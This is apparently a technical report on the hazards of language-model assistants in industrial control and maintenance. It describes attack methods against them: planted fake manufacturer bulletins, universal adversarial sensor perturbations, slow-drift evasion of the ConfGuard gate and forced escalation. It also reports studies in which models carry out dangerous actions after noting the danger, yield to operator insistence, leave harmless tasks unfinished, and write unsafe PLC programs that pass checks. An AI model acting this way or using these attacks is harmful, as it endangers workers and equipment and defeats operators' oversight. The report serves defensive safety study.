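Both filters worked best when the danger was in the wording, as in a request to bypass a guard. Llama-Guard 3 missed every command that was dangerous only because of the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of those 28, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless commands, so it may tend to flag machine commands in general. It had no data on the machine's state to tell the two kinds apart. Operators who get false warnings on half their ordinary requests are likely to start ignoring them or ask someone to turn the filter off.

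Even the "harmless" label depends on the machine's state. The researchers labeled commands harmless on the assumption that guards were intact and interlock conditions were met. The state experiment includes five of the 49 harmless commands in situations where they are unsafe, and Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of them.

Commands outside the permitted range are easier to block, because the filter needs only the limits. When the researchers gave Mistral 7B the rules, it denied 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, up from 8. For line 2, a list of permitted speeds would stop a request for 1.67 metres per second, but not a request for 0.6 metres per second when the buffer is nearly full.

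The model that turns a request into a command offers little protection by itself. Mistral 7B, used this way, proposed actions for 123 of 132 hazardous requests, which asked for out-of-range values, tried to bypass protections or claimed approval. Of the other nine replies, one was an explicit refusal, three named no action, and the researchers' software could not read five. When they added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, the number of proposed actions fell to 83, but the instruction had no effect on the ten requests that claimed approval. The researchers did not check whether the proposed actions were correct or workable commands.

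### When the model has the information and acts anyway

Stronger models might do better once they receive the machine state. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six recent models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. In one task, a robot had to pour leftovers into a waste beaker, but one of the leftovers was bleach and the beaker contained acid. The model's input always included the information that revealed the danger.

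The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered in a chat about what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did not exceed 10% in any setting, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished with the simulated arm or a text version of the same control loop.

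Claude Fable 5.2 rarely acted on a dangerous instruction straight away but often gave in when the operator insisted. In the settings where it controlled the robot step by step, it carried out the original instruction in 2 of 220 cases and gave in after the operator insisted in another 54. The operator's first reply was only a reassurance of the kind supervisors in a hurry give, such as saying that the fridge would be fine until morning.

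In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the danger before acting. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its final report, but still poured them together. A plant therefore cannot treat a warning from the assistant as evidence that it will not carry out the action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested software agents with 2,304 prompts and found the same gap between what models say and what they do. Models still made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

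Alt's tasks took place in simulated kitchens and laboratories, and each had an obvious hazard and a clear right answer. A crowded buffer or a curtain tested at a lower speed is less obvious. But a conveyor command is a much narrower task than controlling a robot arm from camera images, so the percentages could be higher or lower in a factory. The results do show that giving a model the relevant information does not guarantee a safe action, so the final decision needs a safety gate that uses both the rules and the current machine state.

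### When a model writes the control program

An assistant can also build the same mistake into a PLC program, which then repeats it on every run. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that has to lift a part. The program tells the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual, the lift rises without the part. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks whether the gripper is holding anything.

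Kim and colleagues had six models write programs for 100 simulated tasks, half of them in material handling, which includes conveying, gripping and stacking. Each model wrote three programs per task, without tools or a chance to revise them. The simulator ran each program step by step and fed the resulting sensor values back to the program. It separately recorded whether the program completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule, for example by operating equipment without the required interlock or making a prohibited movement.

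On easy material-handling tasks, five of the six models broke safety rules in about 2% of runs or fewer. On hard ones, where separate jobs share equipment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash broke a rule in 32% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 53%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 55%, GPT-4o in 57% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 62%. These figures leave out programs that never ran because they failed an initial check. No model completed more than 28% of the hard material-handling cases.

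A program could complete its task and still be unsafe. Across all 100 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs succeeded in 758 runs but broke a safety rule in 71 of those. An engineer who checked only whether the parts arrived would have missed these violations.

The violation rates apply to first drafts run in a simulator. The simulator does not model contact forces, and nobody has compared it with measurements from real equipment. An engineer would normally test a program before loading it onto a PLC, and newer models may write better ones. But automated checking gave mixed results when Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without four published methods for checking and repairing programs. On hard material-handling tasks, the violation rate was 34% without the methods and between 25% and 48% with them.

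In one failure, an automated check missed an error because the model had made the same mistake in the program and in the requirements it wrote for the check. The program had to release a part onto a receiver, whose sensor turned on once it had received the part. The model misread the signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for it before opening the gripper. The program passed the check, but in the simulation the gripper stayed closed because the sensor could turn on only after the gripper had opened.

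## What stopping and restarting equipment can do

The simulated process stopped when the gripper failed to open, and a standstill is often the best state for a faulty machine. If someone's sleeve catches in the belt on line 2, the belt should stop at once, and an unnecessary stop does far less harm than a late one. But stopping at the wrong moment can ruin a batch or wreck a furnace, and restarting a machine can kill someone working inside it. An assistant needs little authority to cause such harm. Stop and start are among the simplest commands a developer can give it, and neither has a range of permitted values that a simple check could enforce.

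### Why "stop" is not always the safe command

Many processes must keep material moving because it changes when it sits still. Concrete sets in the mixer, and some plastics break down if they stay too long in the hot barrel of a moulding machine. In an aluminium smelter, the molten contents of the cells begin to freeze after a few hours without power, and restarting the cells can take months. In a bakery's tunnel oven, the belt speed determines how long each loaf is heated, so if the belt stops while the burners stay on, everything inside burns.

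Rapid cooling can damage the equipment itself. If the surface of a furnace's brick lining cools much faster than the layers behind it, the lining cracks, which is called thermal shock. Uneven cooling also bends the hot shaft of a large steam turbine if the shaft stands still, so operators keep it turning slowly for hours after a shutdown.

Sometimes the equipment that stops was keeping the process safe. A chemical reaction that gives off heat continues after the cooling pump stops, and the rising temperature speeds it up. In an oven that dries solvent-based paint, a fan carries away flammable vapour. If the fan stops while wet parts are inside, the vapour can reach an explosive concentration.

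Stopping the belt on line 2 causes a smaller problem, which starts upstream. The packing machine that feeds the belt soon has nowhere to put its cartons and jams, unless an interlock stops it too. If it jams, someone has to reach in and pull out the crushed cartons.

A sudden stop can also leave a machine without a record of its position. Some position sensors only count steps from a reference point, so after a power cut the machine has to find that point again before it can move accurately. The PLC may also lose the record of which step it had reached. If a coating robot like Hofmann and colleagues' stopped halfway along a bundle of wire, restarting the job from the beginning would coat the first half twice.

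### Orderly stops, emergency stops and power cuts

How much of this damage occurs depends on how the machine stops.

| | What happens | What keeps working | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly stop | The PLC shuts the process down in sequence: it closes the infeed, empties the oven, slows the motors and parks the robot | Power, cooling, ventilation and position data, for as long as the process needs them | Can take minutes or, for a large furnace, days |
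| Emergency stop | The safety system halts dangerous movement as fast as it safely can | Usually the PLC, the operator screens and any equipment that designers chose to leave on | Product stays wherever it was |
| Power cut | Everything without a backup supply stops | Batteries and generators, if the plant has them | Cooling may fail, and raised loads can fall if no brake holds them |

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on to brake the machine and cuts it once the machine is at rest, which is better for a heavy roller that would otherwise keep turning. In both cases, designers have decided beforehand what should stay on, whereas nobody makes that decision in a power cut.

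An operator who types "stop line 2" presumably wants an orderly stop, but the result depends on how the assistant's tool carries out the command. If the tool triggers the PLC's own stop sequence, the machines shut down in the order the programmers intended. If it only sets the belt's speed setpoint to zero, the belt stops but the packing machine may keep running. If it switches off the motor drive, the belt coasts to a stop. The assistant could truthfully report in each case that line 2 has stopped.

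A check that blocks false stop commands from the assistant could also block a necessary one. The emergency stop makes this problem easier to resolve because its buttons and light curtains work without the assistant, so people can still halt the machine if the check delays or refuses the assistant's command. A plant that relied on the assistant for emergency stops could not screen the assistant's stop commands as freely.

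### Restarting with someone inside

Suppose a technician is reaching into the labelling machine to peel off a torn label. A supervisor in the office sees that line 2 has stopped and asks the assistant to get it moving. The assistant finds no active alarm and outputs the start command. If no sensor covers the area around the technician's hand, nothing in the machine state indicates that anyone is there.

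Lockout prevents this kind of accident. Before starting work, the technician shuts the machine down, switches off its energy supply at the isolator and locks the switch with a personal padlock. The technician then releases any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised load, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it has no power. Only the person who fitted the padlock should remove it. An assistant cannot start a motor that has no electricity, whatever led it to send the command.

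An emergency stop is no substitute for lockout, because somebody else can release the button. The riskiest jobs may be small ones, such as clearing a jam, because workers often save time by relying on an open guard or a stopped belt instead of locking out the machine. US rules exempt some minor, routine tasks during production from lockout if other measures protect the worker effectively. If those measures depend on the ordinary PLC, a wrong start command might start the machine despite them.

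The US government estimates that about 3 million workers service equipment and face the greatest risk if employers do not use lockout properly. Compliance with its lockout standard prevents an estimated 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, and workers injured by hazardous energy lose an average of 24 working days. A study by the United Auto Workers, a US union, attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate control of hazardous energy. These figures are old, include releases of stored energy as well as unexpected start-up, and do not show how often a software command was the cause.

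As a second protection, machinery standards prohibit a machine from restarting when someone releases its emergency-stop button. Releasing the button may only permit a restart, which requires a separate, deliberate command. Otherwise, everything that had been running could start moving as soon as the button was released, even if the danger that led to the stop was still there. The person at the button may also not be able to see the far side of the machine.

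The rule requiring a separate start command works best when the start button is at the machine and the person pressing it has looked around first. If the programmers let an assistant's tool call set the same variable as the start button, the assistant can send the PLC the required command even if nobody has looked around.

### Faults, hot motors and the wrong order

A restart can also damage equipment when nobody is nearby. If a machine stopped because a bearing seized, restarting it may break the shaft. Resetting the alarm clears the message but does not repair the bearing, so an assistant that treats a cleared alarm as a repaired fault could try to restart the machine several times.

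Repeated attempts to start an electric motor can overheat it. A common type of industrial motor, connected directly to the mains, draws about six times its full-load current while it gets up to speed. Heating in the windings rises with the square of the current, so they heat up about 36 times as fast as at full load. A five-second start produces as much heat in the windings as three minutes of running at full load, and the motor's cooling fan is barely turning at first. Manufacturers commonly allow large motors two starts in a row from cold, or one if the motor is already hot. The motor that drives the belt on line 2 is at less risk because its drive limits the starting current.

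Equipment also has to be started in the right order. Conveyors normally start from the downstream end, so that each belt has somewhere to deliver its load. A gearbox may need its oil pump running first. A fan has to blow any unburnt gas out of a furnace before the gas burner lights, because a spark could otherwise cause an explosion. An assistant can issue the correct commands in the wrong order.

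### Which harms the existing protections prevent

Interlocks and safety systems normally protect against the most violent of these failures. Guard switches and light curtains prevent movement while a worker is in the area they cover. Burner controls keep the gas valve closed until the fan has run for a set time, and a properly designed paint oven cuts the heat if its fan fails. Overload relays disconnect a motor that draws too much current for too long. On a well-programmed line, each conveyor starts only after the next one has started.

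Safety systems offer much less protection against an unnecessary stop. Most respond to danger by stopping the machine, so they don't prevent something else from stopping it first. They are not designed to detect that a batch will harden, that today's order is late or that the line has already stopped nine times this week. They also can't detect a person in a spot that no sensor covers. Where stopping is dangerous, as with a cooling pump, engineers have to anticipate the danger and add a backup pump or an interlock.

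Attackers can also target the safety system. Chigullapally and colleagues cite Triton, malicious software aimed at an industrial plant's safety controllers. An assistant on an engineering workstation that can reach both the ordinary PLCs and the safety controllers would weaken the separation between them, which the safety system's protection depends on.

### What a false stop costs

Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) estimates that an hour of unplanned downtime costs a large consumer goods plant $36,000, or $600 a minute. Suppose the assistant misreads a work order and stops production at the packaging plant for ten minutes. Staff then need 30 minutes to clear half-finished cartons, reheat the glue and check the first labels. They throw away 200 cartons worth $10 each.

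The alternative in the table is ten separate stops of one minute. Each takes eight minutes to recover from and spoils 50 cartons. Only the hourly cost comes from the survey, and the other numbers are invented.

| | One ten-minute stop | Ten one-minute stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time stopped | 10 minutes, $6,000 | 10 minutes, $6,000 |
| Restart time | 30 minutes, $18,000 | 80 minutes, $48,000 |
| Scrap | 200 cartons, $2,000 | 500 cartons, $5,000 |
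| Total | $26,000 | $59,000 |

A manager who counted only the stopped minutes would put both losses at $6,000. The restart time could well be longer than assumed here. In the Siemens survey, plants took an average of 81 minutes to get production running again, up from 49 minutes five years earlier. At 81 minutes, the single stop would cost $56,600. But the average includes stoppages in which something broke, so recovering from a false stop should usually take less time.

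Short stops could also help an attacker stay hidden. The average plant in the survey had 25 unplanned stoppages a month, so staff might mistake ten more for ordinary maintenance problems.

The hourly cost is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from Siemens, which sells software for preventing downtime, and is based on 181 interviews with data up to March 2023. It also describes large sites, and a plant that can make up lost output with overtime loses less. Hourly costs range from $36,000 in consumer goods to $2.3 million in car making, and can reach $150,000 for smaller manufacturers.

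Surveys by another supplier, ABB, which makes motors and drives, give a similarly wide range. In *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, 76% of 3,600 decision-makers put the cost of downtime between $10,000 and $500,000 an hour, and another 7% put it higher. An earlier ABB survey found a typical cost of about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, the two cases in the table would cost roughly $85,000 and $193,000.

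### What cyber incidents have damaged

Recorded attacks on industrial companies show how much larger the losses can be. *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014), the annual report of Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), describes an attack on a steelworks. The attackers used deceptive emails to enter the office network and from there reached the production networks. Control components and then whole installations began to fail, so the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The BSI did not name the steelworks or list the broken parts. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* says no injuries were reported.

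The damage at Khouzestan Steel in Iran is harder to establish. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked the company and two other Iranian steelmakers. It published video that appeared to show machinery at Khouzestan spilling molten steel and starting a fire after workers had moved away. The company stopped work, but its chief executive said it had prevented damage to the production lines.

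At Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, the loss came from halted production. An attack in late August 2025 forced the company to shut down its IT systems. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that its UK factories made no cars for five weeks from 1 September. They normally produce about 1,000 a day, according to *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Wells, 2025). The centre said the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected OT.

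Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (25 September 2025) describes a "controlled, phased restart" that began with systems for invoices, supplier payments and spare parts. Even with working machines, a factory can't build cars if it can't order or pay for components.

No factory assistant was involved in these three cases, or in a 2013 malfunction that the BSI describes in the same report. The malfunction is closer than the three cases to an unintentional mistake by an assistant. During commissioning at a gas network in southern Germany, a control command probably accidentally reached the systems that run Austria's power grid. Some components could not process the message properly and kept forwarding it in an endless loop. Operators kept the grid stable only with great effort. The flood of messages also overfilled the logs, so investigators never fully established the cause.

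*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey in which 34% of nearly 700 respondents reported at least one industrial cyber incident in the past year, up from 22% in the previous survey. Of those incidents, 72% caused downtime, and the longest shutdown lasted a year. The share of respondents reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13%. Only 15% said they could safely run critical processes manually for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The survey covers every kind of attack, including ransomware and stolen passwords, and does not single out assistants.

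### No known accident caused by a factory assistant

As of early December 2026, no language-model assistant is publicly known to have stopped a factory by mistake, damaged its equipment or injured a worker. Several reports are close enough to be mistaken for such a case.

*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an AI agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had too much access, but it did not control any machinery.

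In other cases, the AI belonged to the attacker, not the plant. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to prepare attacks on Siemens S7 controllers. The agencies called this "an active threat" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The activity they described consisted of reconnaissance and developing the means to attack.

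*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated OT laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. The models took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network. The test is strong evidence of what an attacker's agents can do in such a laboratory, but it was not an industrial accident.

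Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The prediction covers all kinds of AI in systems that interact with the physical world.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that assistants are safe. Few plants appear to have let one write to their control systems, so there have been few chances for an accident. Companies also have little reason to publicise a brief stoppage, and a $26,000 loss would rarely make the news. Even the plant's engineers could miss the cause. The PLC's log would show a valid stop command, and unless someone had also kept a record of the assistant's tool calls, the engineers might conclude that an operator had pressed the wrong button.

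## How false maintenance advice causes damage

An assistant that cannot send commands to equipment can still cause damage if a technician relies on its false advice. Suppose the assistant at the packaging plant reports that the bearing in line 2's belt motor will last another three months. The maintenance team turns to other jobs, and the bearing seizes the following week. An investigator would not find the advice in the PLC's log, because the assistant never sent the PLC a command.

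A survey by NIST, the US standards agency, found that only 17.3% of maintenance at US manufacturers in 2016 was predictive, meaning that staff timed it from the condition of the equipment. Another 45.7% was reactive, which usually means waiting until something breaks. NIST also estimated that preventable maintenance problems cost a large part of US manufacturing $119.1 billion that year, which gives manufacturers a strong incentive to predict failures better.

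### From sensor readings to a work order

A maintenance assistant can combine a language model with a conventional prediction program. The program estimates a part's remaining useful life, which is the time or number of operating cycles left before it fails. On line 2, the process might run as follows:

1. Sensors on the belt motor record vibration, temperature and current. The software takes the most recent stretch of readings, called a window.
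2. The prediction program turns the window into an estimate, say 70 days.
3. The assistant searches the manuals and past maintenance notes for the procedure that applies.
4. The language model reads the estimate and the procedure, and outputs a decision: maintain now, inspect, or take no action.
5. If there is work to do, the model fills in a work order with a part number, the qualifications the technician needs, and a date.

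The technician receives only the work order. It looks the same whether the estimate in step 2 was right or wrong, and whether the passage from step 3 came from the manufacturer or an attacker.

Researchers have built assistants that cover parts of this process. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one that reads condition data and technicians' notes, raises alarms and suggests what the fault is. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) presents another that analyses work orders by writing and running code. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) discusses a benchmark with separate agents for sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders. The best model in the original tests, GPT-4.1,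 which is now outdated, completed at most about 65% of the tasks.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

False advice can lead staff to skip maintenance that a machine needs or to replace a healthy part too early. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) discusses a simple rule under which staff replace a part if its chance of failing before the next check, multiplied by the cost of a failure, is at least the cost of replacing it now.

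*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) puts the cost of an unnecessary maintenance job at $200 and the cost of a missed failure at $50,000. At those costs, replacing a part is worth the money once its chance of failure reaches 0.4%. The table applies these costs to the bearing on line 2, using invented failure chances.

| | True chance of failure before the next check | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of replacing | Expected loss from the false advice |
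|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing that the assistant calls healthy | 20% | $10,000 | $200 | $9,800 |
| Healthy bearing that the assistant calls worn | 0.1% | $50 | $200 | $150 |

Suppressing the repair costs about 65 times as much as replacing the healthy bearing. The rule is approximate because it covers only the time until the next check. Kamariotis and colleagues simulated 2,000 components and found that replacing parts earlier, at a lower chance of failure than the rule requires, reduced long-run costs at every price ratio they tried.

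NASA's formula for scoring programs that predict remaining life also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. According to *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an error of *d* cycles adds a penalty of e^(*d*/10) if the program overestimates remaining life and e^(*d*/13) if it underestimates it. For an error of 50 cycles, the penalties are about 148 and 47.

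Premature replacement can itself cause failures, because new parts can be faulty and technicians can fit them badly. NASA's guide to reliability-centred maintenance warns that arbitrary preventive work often raises the average failure rate. The $200 also leaves out lost production. If replacing the bearing stops the line for an extra hour, the false alarm costs $36,200, using the earlier figure of $36,000 an hour for a large consumer goods plant. An attacker could also cause many false alarms at once, and even at $200 each, 250 of them would cost as much as one missed failure.

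### Planted bulletins and altered readings

Arunkumar and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a maintenance assistant, with and without their safety gate, ConfGuard. Their main data came from a NASA collection of simulated turbofan engines, the type that powers most airliners. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) explains that each engine starts out normal and then develops a fault, which in the training data grows until the engine fails. The main tests used a subset of 100 engines for training and 100 for testing, all with the same operating condition and the same kind of fault, a deteriorating compressor.

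The prediction program was trained to estimate remaining life, up to a cap of 125 cycles, from 30 cycles of sensor data at a time. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, then chose the urgency and filled in the work order. The researchers attacked this process in two ways.

The text attack added 200 malicious passages to a collection of 500 passages from mock manuals. Some called for immediate replacement, and others were meant to suppress maintenance, halt the machine or change a job's priority. In one example, the estimate was 70 cycles, which called for an inspection. A fake manufacturer's bulletin led the model to order immediate maintenance instead. The work order still gave the correct estimate, so a check that looked only for false numbers would have missed the error.

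*Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) introduces the sensor attack. The attacker calculates one pattern of small changes in advance and adds it to every window of sensor data. Earlier attacks, such as the one in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), required the attacker to capture sensor data and calculate new changes from it.

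Basak and colleagues changed each reading by at most 1% of the sensor's range, too little to see on a graph. The share of one prediction program's estimates that were at least 10% too high rose from 28% to 87%. Changes calculated using a different program raised the share to 85%, so an attacker may not need a copy of the plant's program.

In the ConfGuard experiment, the pattern had the opposite effect, making healthy engines look close to failure. It moved estimates by 65 cycles on average and, without a safety gate, would have triggered needless maintenance for 70% of healthy windows. In a search for the largest changes an attacker could cause, the median was 67 cycles downwards but only 8.8 upwards. Overestimating remaining life, the more serious error, was therefore harder to cause with this prediction program, but the earlier results show that this is not true of every program.

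### How ConfGuard checks the advice

ConfGuard's sensor check relies on a simple fact about wear. Unless someone repairs the machine, its remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If R(t) is the remaining life after cycle t, then:

R(t) − 1 ≤ R(t + 1) ≤ R(t)

The formula includes "at most" because the count of remaining cycles is capped at 125. An engine with 200 cycles left counts as having 125, and still does ten cycles later. If an engine had 80 cycles left ten cycles ago, it must now have between 70 and 80. An estimate of 20 or 110 would mean that something is wrong with the readings or the prediction.

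Real estimates fluctuate, so ConfGuard allows some deviation from the formula. It compares each new estimate with the median of the last 30 it accepted, after adjusting them for the cycles that have passed. If the new estimate is above or below that median by more than a set tolerance, the case goes to a person without reaching the language model. The researchers set the tolerance using engines that were not under attack, aiming to send no more than 5% of an engine's normal windows to a person on average.

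A separate decision check guards against planted text. It puts a margin of about 28 cycles on either side of the estimate, and a fixed rule converts this range into one of the three urgency decisions. If the model's decision differs, ConfGuard rejects it and has the model try once more with restricted options. If the second decision also differs, ConfGuard refers the case to a person.

The paper is inconsistent about this rule. The printed version triggers immediate maintenance only when the whole range is below 25 cycles, which would require a negative estimate. The paper's later calculations fit a rule that triggers it when the bottom of the range falls below 25.

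### What the checks stopped

The researchers first calculated what a hidden attacker could achieve against the sensor check alone. This attacker knows the tolerance, alters one window and keeps the false estimate just within it. Across 10,196 test windows, the attacker could trigger needless maintenance in 4.6% of healthy cases but could never suppress maintenance on a failing engine. ConfGuard sent 2.7% of normal windows to a person.

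The corresponding attack figures were 52.9% and 15.1% for a simpler check that only tests whether an estimate lies within a fixed range for that type of engine. The improvement is therefore measured against a weak check rather than an assistant with no protection. The simpler check misses suppression because it accepts any estimate that is normal for the engine type, such as 90 cycles, even if that particular engine had 12 cycles left the day before.

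A statistical detector that looks for unusual sensor readings stopped the fixed pattern completely, slightly outperforming ConfGuard. But when the attacker adapted the changes to stay below the detector's threshold, the changes caused false alarms in 50.4% of healthy windows. Training the prediction program on altered readings failed in much the same way, with false alarms in 48.5% of healthy windows.

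The next tests included the language model, with 300 cases for each kind of attack. The "defended prompt" in the table contained the decision rule and an instruction to resist manipulation. The source check, a common type of safety gate, tracks which tools the model may use and whether a value came from a retrieved document. The attack percentages are success rates.

| Protection | Normal cases sent to a person | Planted text changes urgency | Altered sensor data | Planted text changes other fields |
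|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 0% | 76% |
| Defended prompt | – | 29% | 54% | 18% |
| Defended prompt and source check | 0% | 29% | 54% | 0% |
| ConfGuard, sensor check only | 8% | 26% | 8% | 16% |
| ConfGuard, decision check only | 0% | 0% | 88% | 18% |
| ConfGuard, both checks | 8% | 0% | 12% | 16% |
| ConfGuard and source check | 8% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The unprotected assistant recommended an overhaul in all 300 normal cases, so false sensor readings could not make its advice any more alarming. The researchers did not count those overhauls as harmful. The 0% for altered sensor data in the top row therefore does not mean that the assistant was safe.

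ConfGuard's 0% attack success rate for urgency also needs careful interpretation, as the researchers acknowledge. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a different decision from the fixed rule, and the decision check rejects all such decisions. The result confirms that the software worked as designed, but the protection comes from taking the choice of urgency away from the model, which still chooses the parts, technician and date.

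The decision check can also make a sensor attack worse. With only the defended prompt, the model sometimes responded to a false estimate by recommending a harmless inspection. The decision check rejected that answer because it didn't match the false estimate, and the model then ordered needless work. The attack's success rate therefore rose from 54% to 88% when the decision check worked alone.

Qwen3-14B was unreliable even without an attacker. It broke a three-line rule for choosing maintenance urgency in 41% of normal cases, and four other small models broke it in 46% to 65%. In most of these errors, the models recommended an inspection when the rule called for immediate maintenance or no action. One retry corrected all of the errors. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so these error rates are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

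### Slow attacks and wrong work orders

An attacker can get around the sensor check by lowering the estimate a little at a time. Each estimate that ConfGuard accepts joins the history it uses to check the next one, so the permitted range moves down with the false readings. An attacker who did this on every window could cause false alarms in 63.8% of healthy windows, and a healthy engine could appear to need immediate maintenance after about four windows.

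Updating the reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, reduced the figure to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the figure was 65.5%, slightly worse than with the original method, because the reference had become too old to be useful.

ConfGuard also does little to protect the rest of the work order. Planted text that changed the part number, the technician's certification or the date, but not the urgency, succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 18% for the defended prompt. Adding the source check stopped these attacks but sent 24% of the attacked cases to a person.

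Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that such errors cost roughly $100 to $2,000 each, reasoning that staff can correct them at the next visit. This seems too optimistic. If the bearing on line 2 will fail on Thursday, a work order marked "maintain now" but dated the following Monday is no better at preventing the failure than one marked "no action". The wrong bearing may fit and then fail early, and a technician sent without the right electrical training could be injured.

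### Forcing every decision onto a person

An attacker can also exploit the safety gate's caution by making every window look suspicious, rather than hiding the altered readings, so that ConfGuard keeps escalating to a human. This forced escalation worked in 96.1% of cases. It blocked almost all useful advice without causing the assistant to give false advice.

The researchers assume a maintenance planner needs 30 minutes to review each case, at a cost of $45. For every 100 decisions, the attack would create about 48 hours of review work, compared with four hours in the same experiment without an attack. A real fault could wait in the queue behind dozens of false ones.

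Forced escalation is at least easy to notice, because staff who normally review a few cases a day would soon see the increase. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest monitoring the number of cases and limiting how many each machine may send, but they tested neither measure. A plant that sets a limit also needs a rule for the cases above it, because accepting them automatically would let the attacker's false readings through.

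### From jet engines to factory machines

Researchers use simulated engines partly because real records of machine wear are scarce. NASA's *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* explains that closely monitored machines usually get maintenance before they fail, while those that do fail often had no suitable sensors. *CruiseBench* (2026) notes that the simulated data contain only one sensor snapshot per engine cycle, so they don't show changes during a flight. Many faults in motors and gearboxes show up in rapid vibrations that a single snapshot would miss.

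The closest equipment to a factory machine in the ConfGuard tests was an air compressor on a metro train in Porto. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) contains the compressor's real pressure, temperature, motor-current and valve readings. With ConfGuard in use, a hidden attacker who altered a single window of these readings could trigger needless maintenance in 10.4% of healthy cases and suppress necessary maintenance in 18.3% of failing ones, compared with 99.8% and 50.0% under the fixed-range check. ConfGuard helped much less here than on the main set of engines, where it eliminated suppression. It also sent 7.5% of normal windows to a person, more than the 5% target.

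Suppression remained possible partly because the estimates were too uncertain. ConfGuard had to tolerate an error of 2.5 days, but maintenance became urgent when the compressor had two days left. The test covered only two failures of one compressor. The researchers' method needs records from at least 19 similar machines to guarantee the 5% target on average, and a plant with a single labelling machine will not have them.

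Some factory equipment also fails with little warning. In a simulated fleet whose estimates stayed at the maximum and then dropped suddenly, a hidden attacker could cause false alarms in 65.9% of healthy windows, compared with 5.5% when the estimates followed wear smoothly. After a genuine sudden fault, such as a forklift hitting the belt motor on line 2, the estimate should drop at once, but ConfGuard would flag the drop as suspicious and send the case to a person, which is reasonable if someone looks at it quickly.

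The formula fails after a repair, because a repair can legitimately increase remaining life. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*, Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026) call the wear pattern in the NASA data unrealistic and build a simulation in which maintenance restores 60% to 80% of an engine's lost health. A gate like ConfGuard would therefore need to start a new history after each repair. If it relied on maintenance notes to detect repairs, an attacker could falsely write that someone had replaced the worn bearing on line 2, and the gate would accept a false estimate of a long remaining life.

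## How tuning process parameters goes wrong

An assistant that tunes a process can change setpoints many times in a shift, and the machine may seem to run normally until someone tests the product. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists welding current, injection-moulding temperature and cutting parameters among the values that factory agents recommend or adjust. Even when each of a machine's settings is within its permitted range, the combination can be wrong.

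### A slow layer above fast controllers

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Ordinary controllers make the fast adjustments, while a supervisor above them occasionally changes their setpoints. A language model is too slow to hold an oven's temperature by operating the gas valve, but it can choose a new temperature setpoint every five minutes. Human operators and conventional software already do this job in many plants.

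The interlocks and safety system keep working, but the fast controllers hold a bad setpoint just as accurately as a good one.

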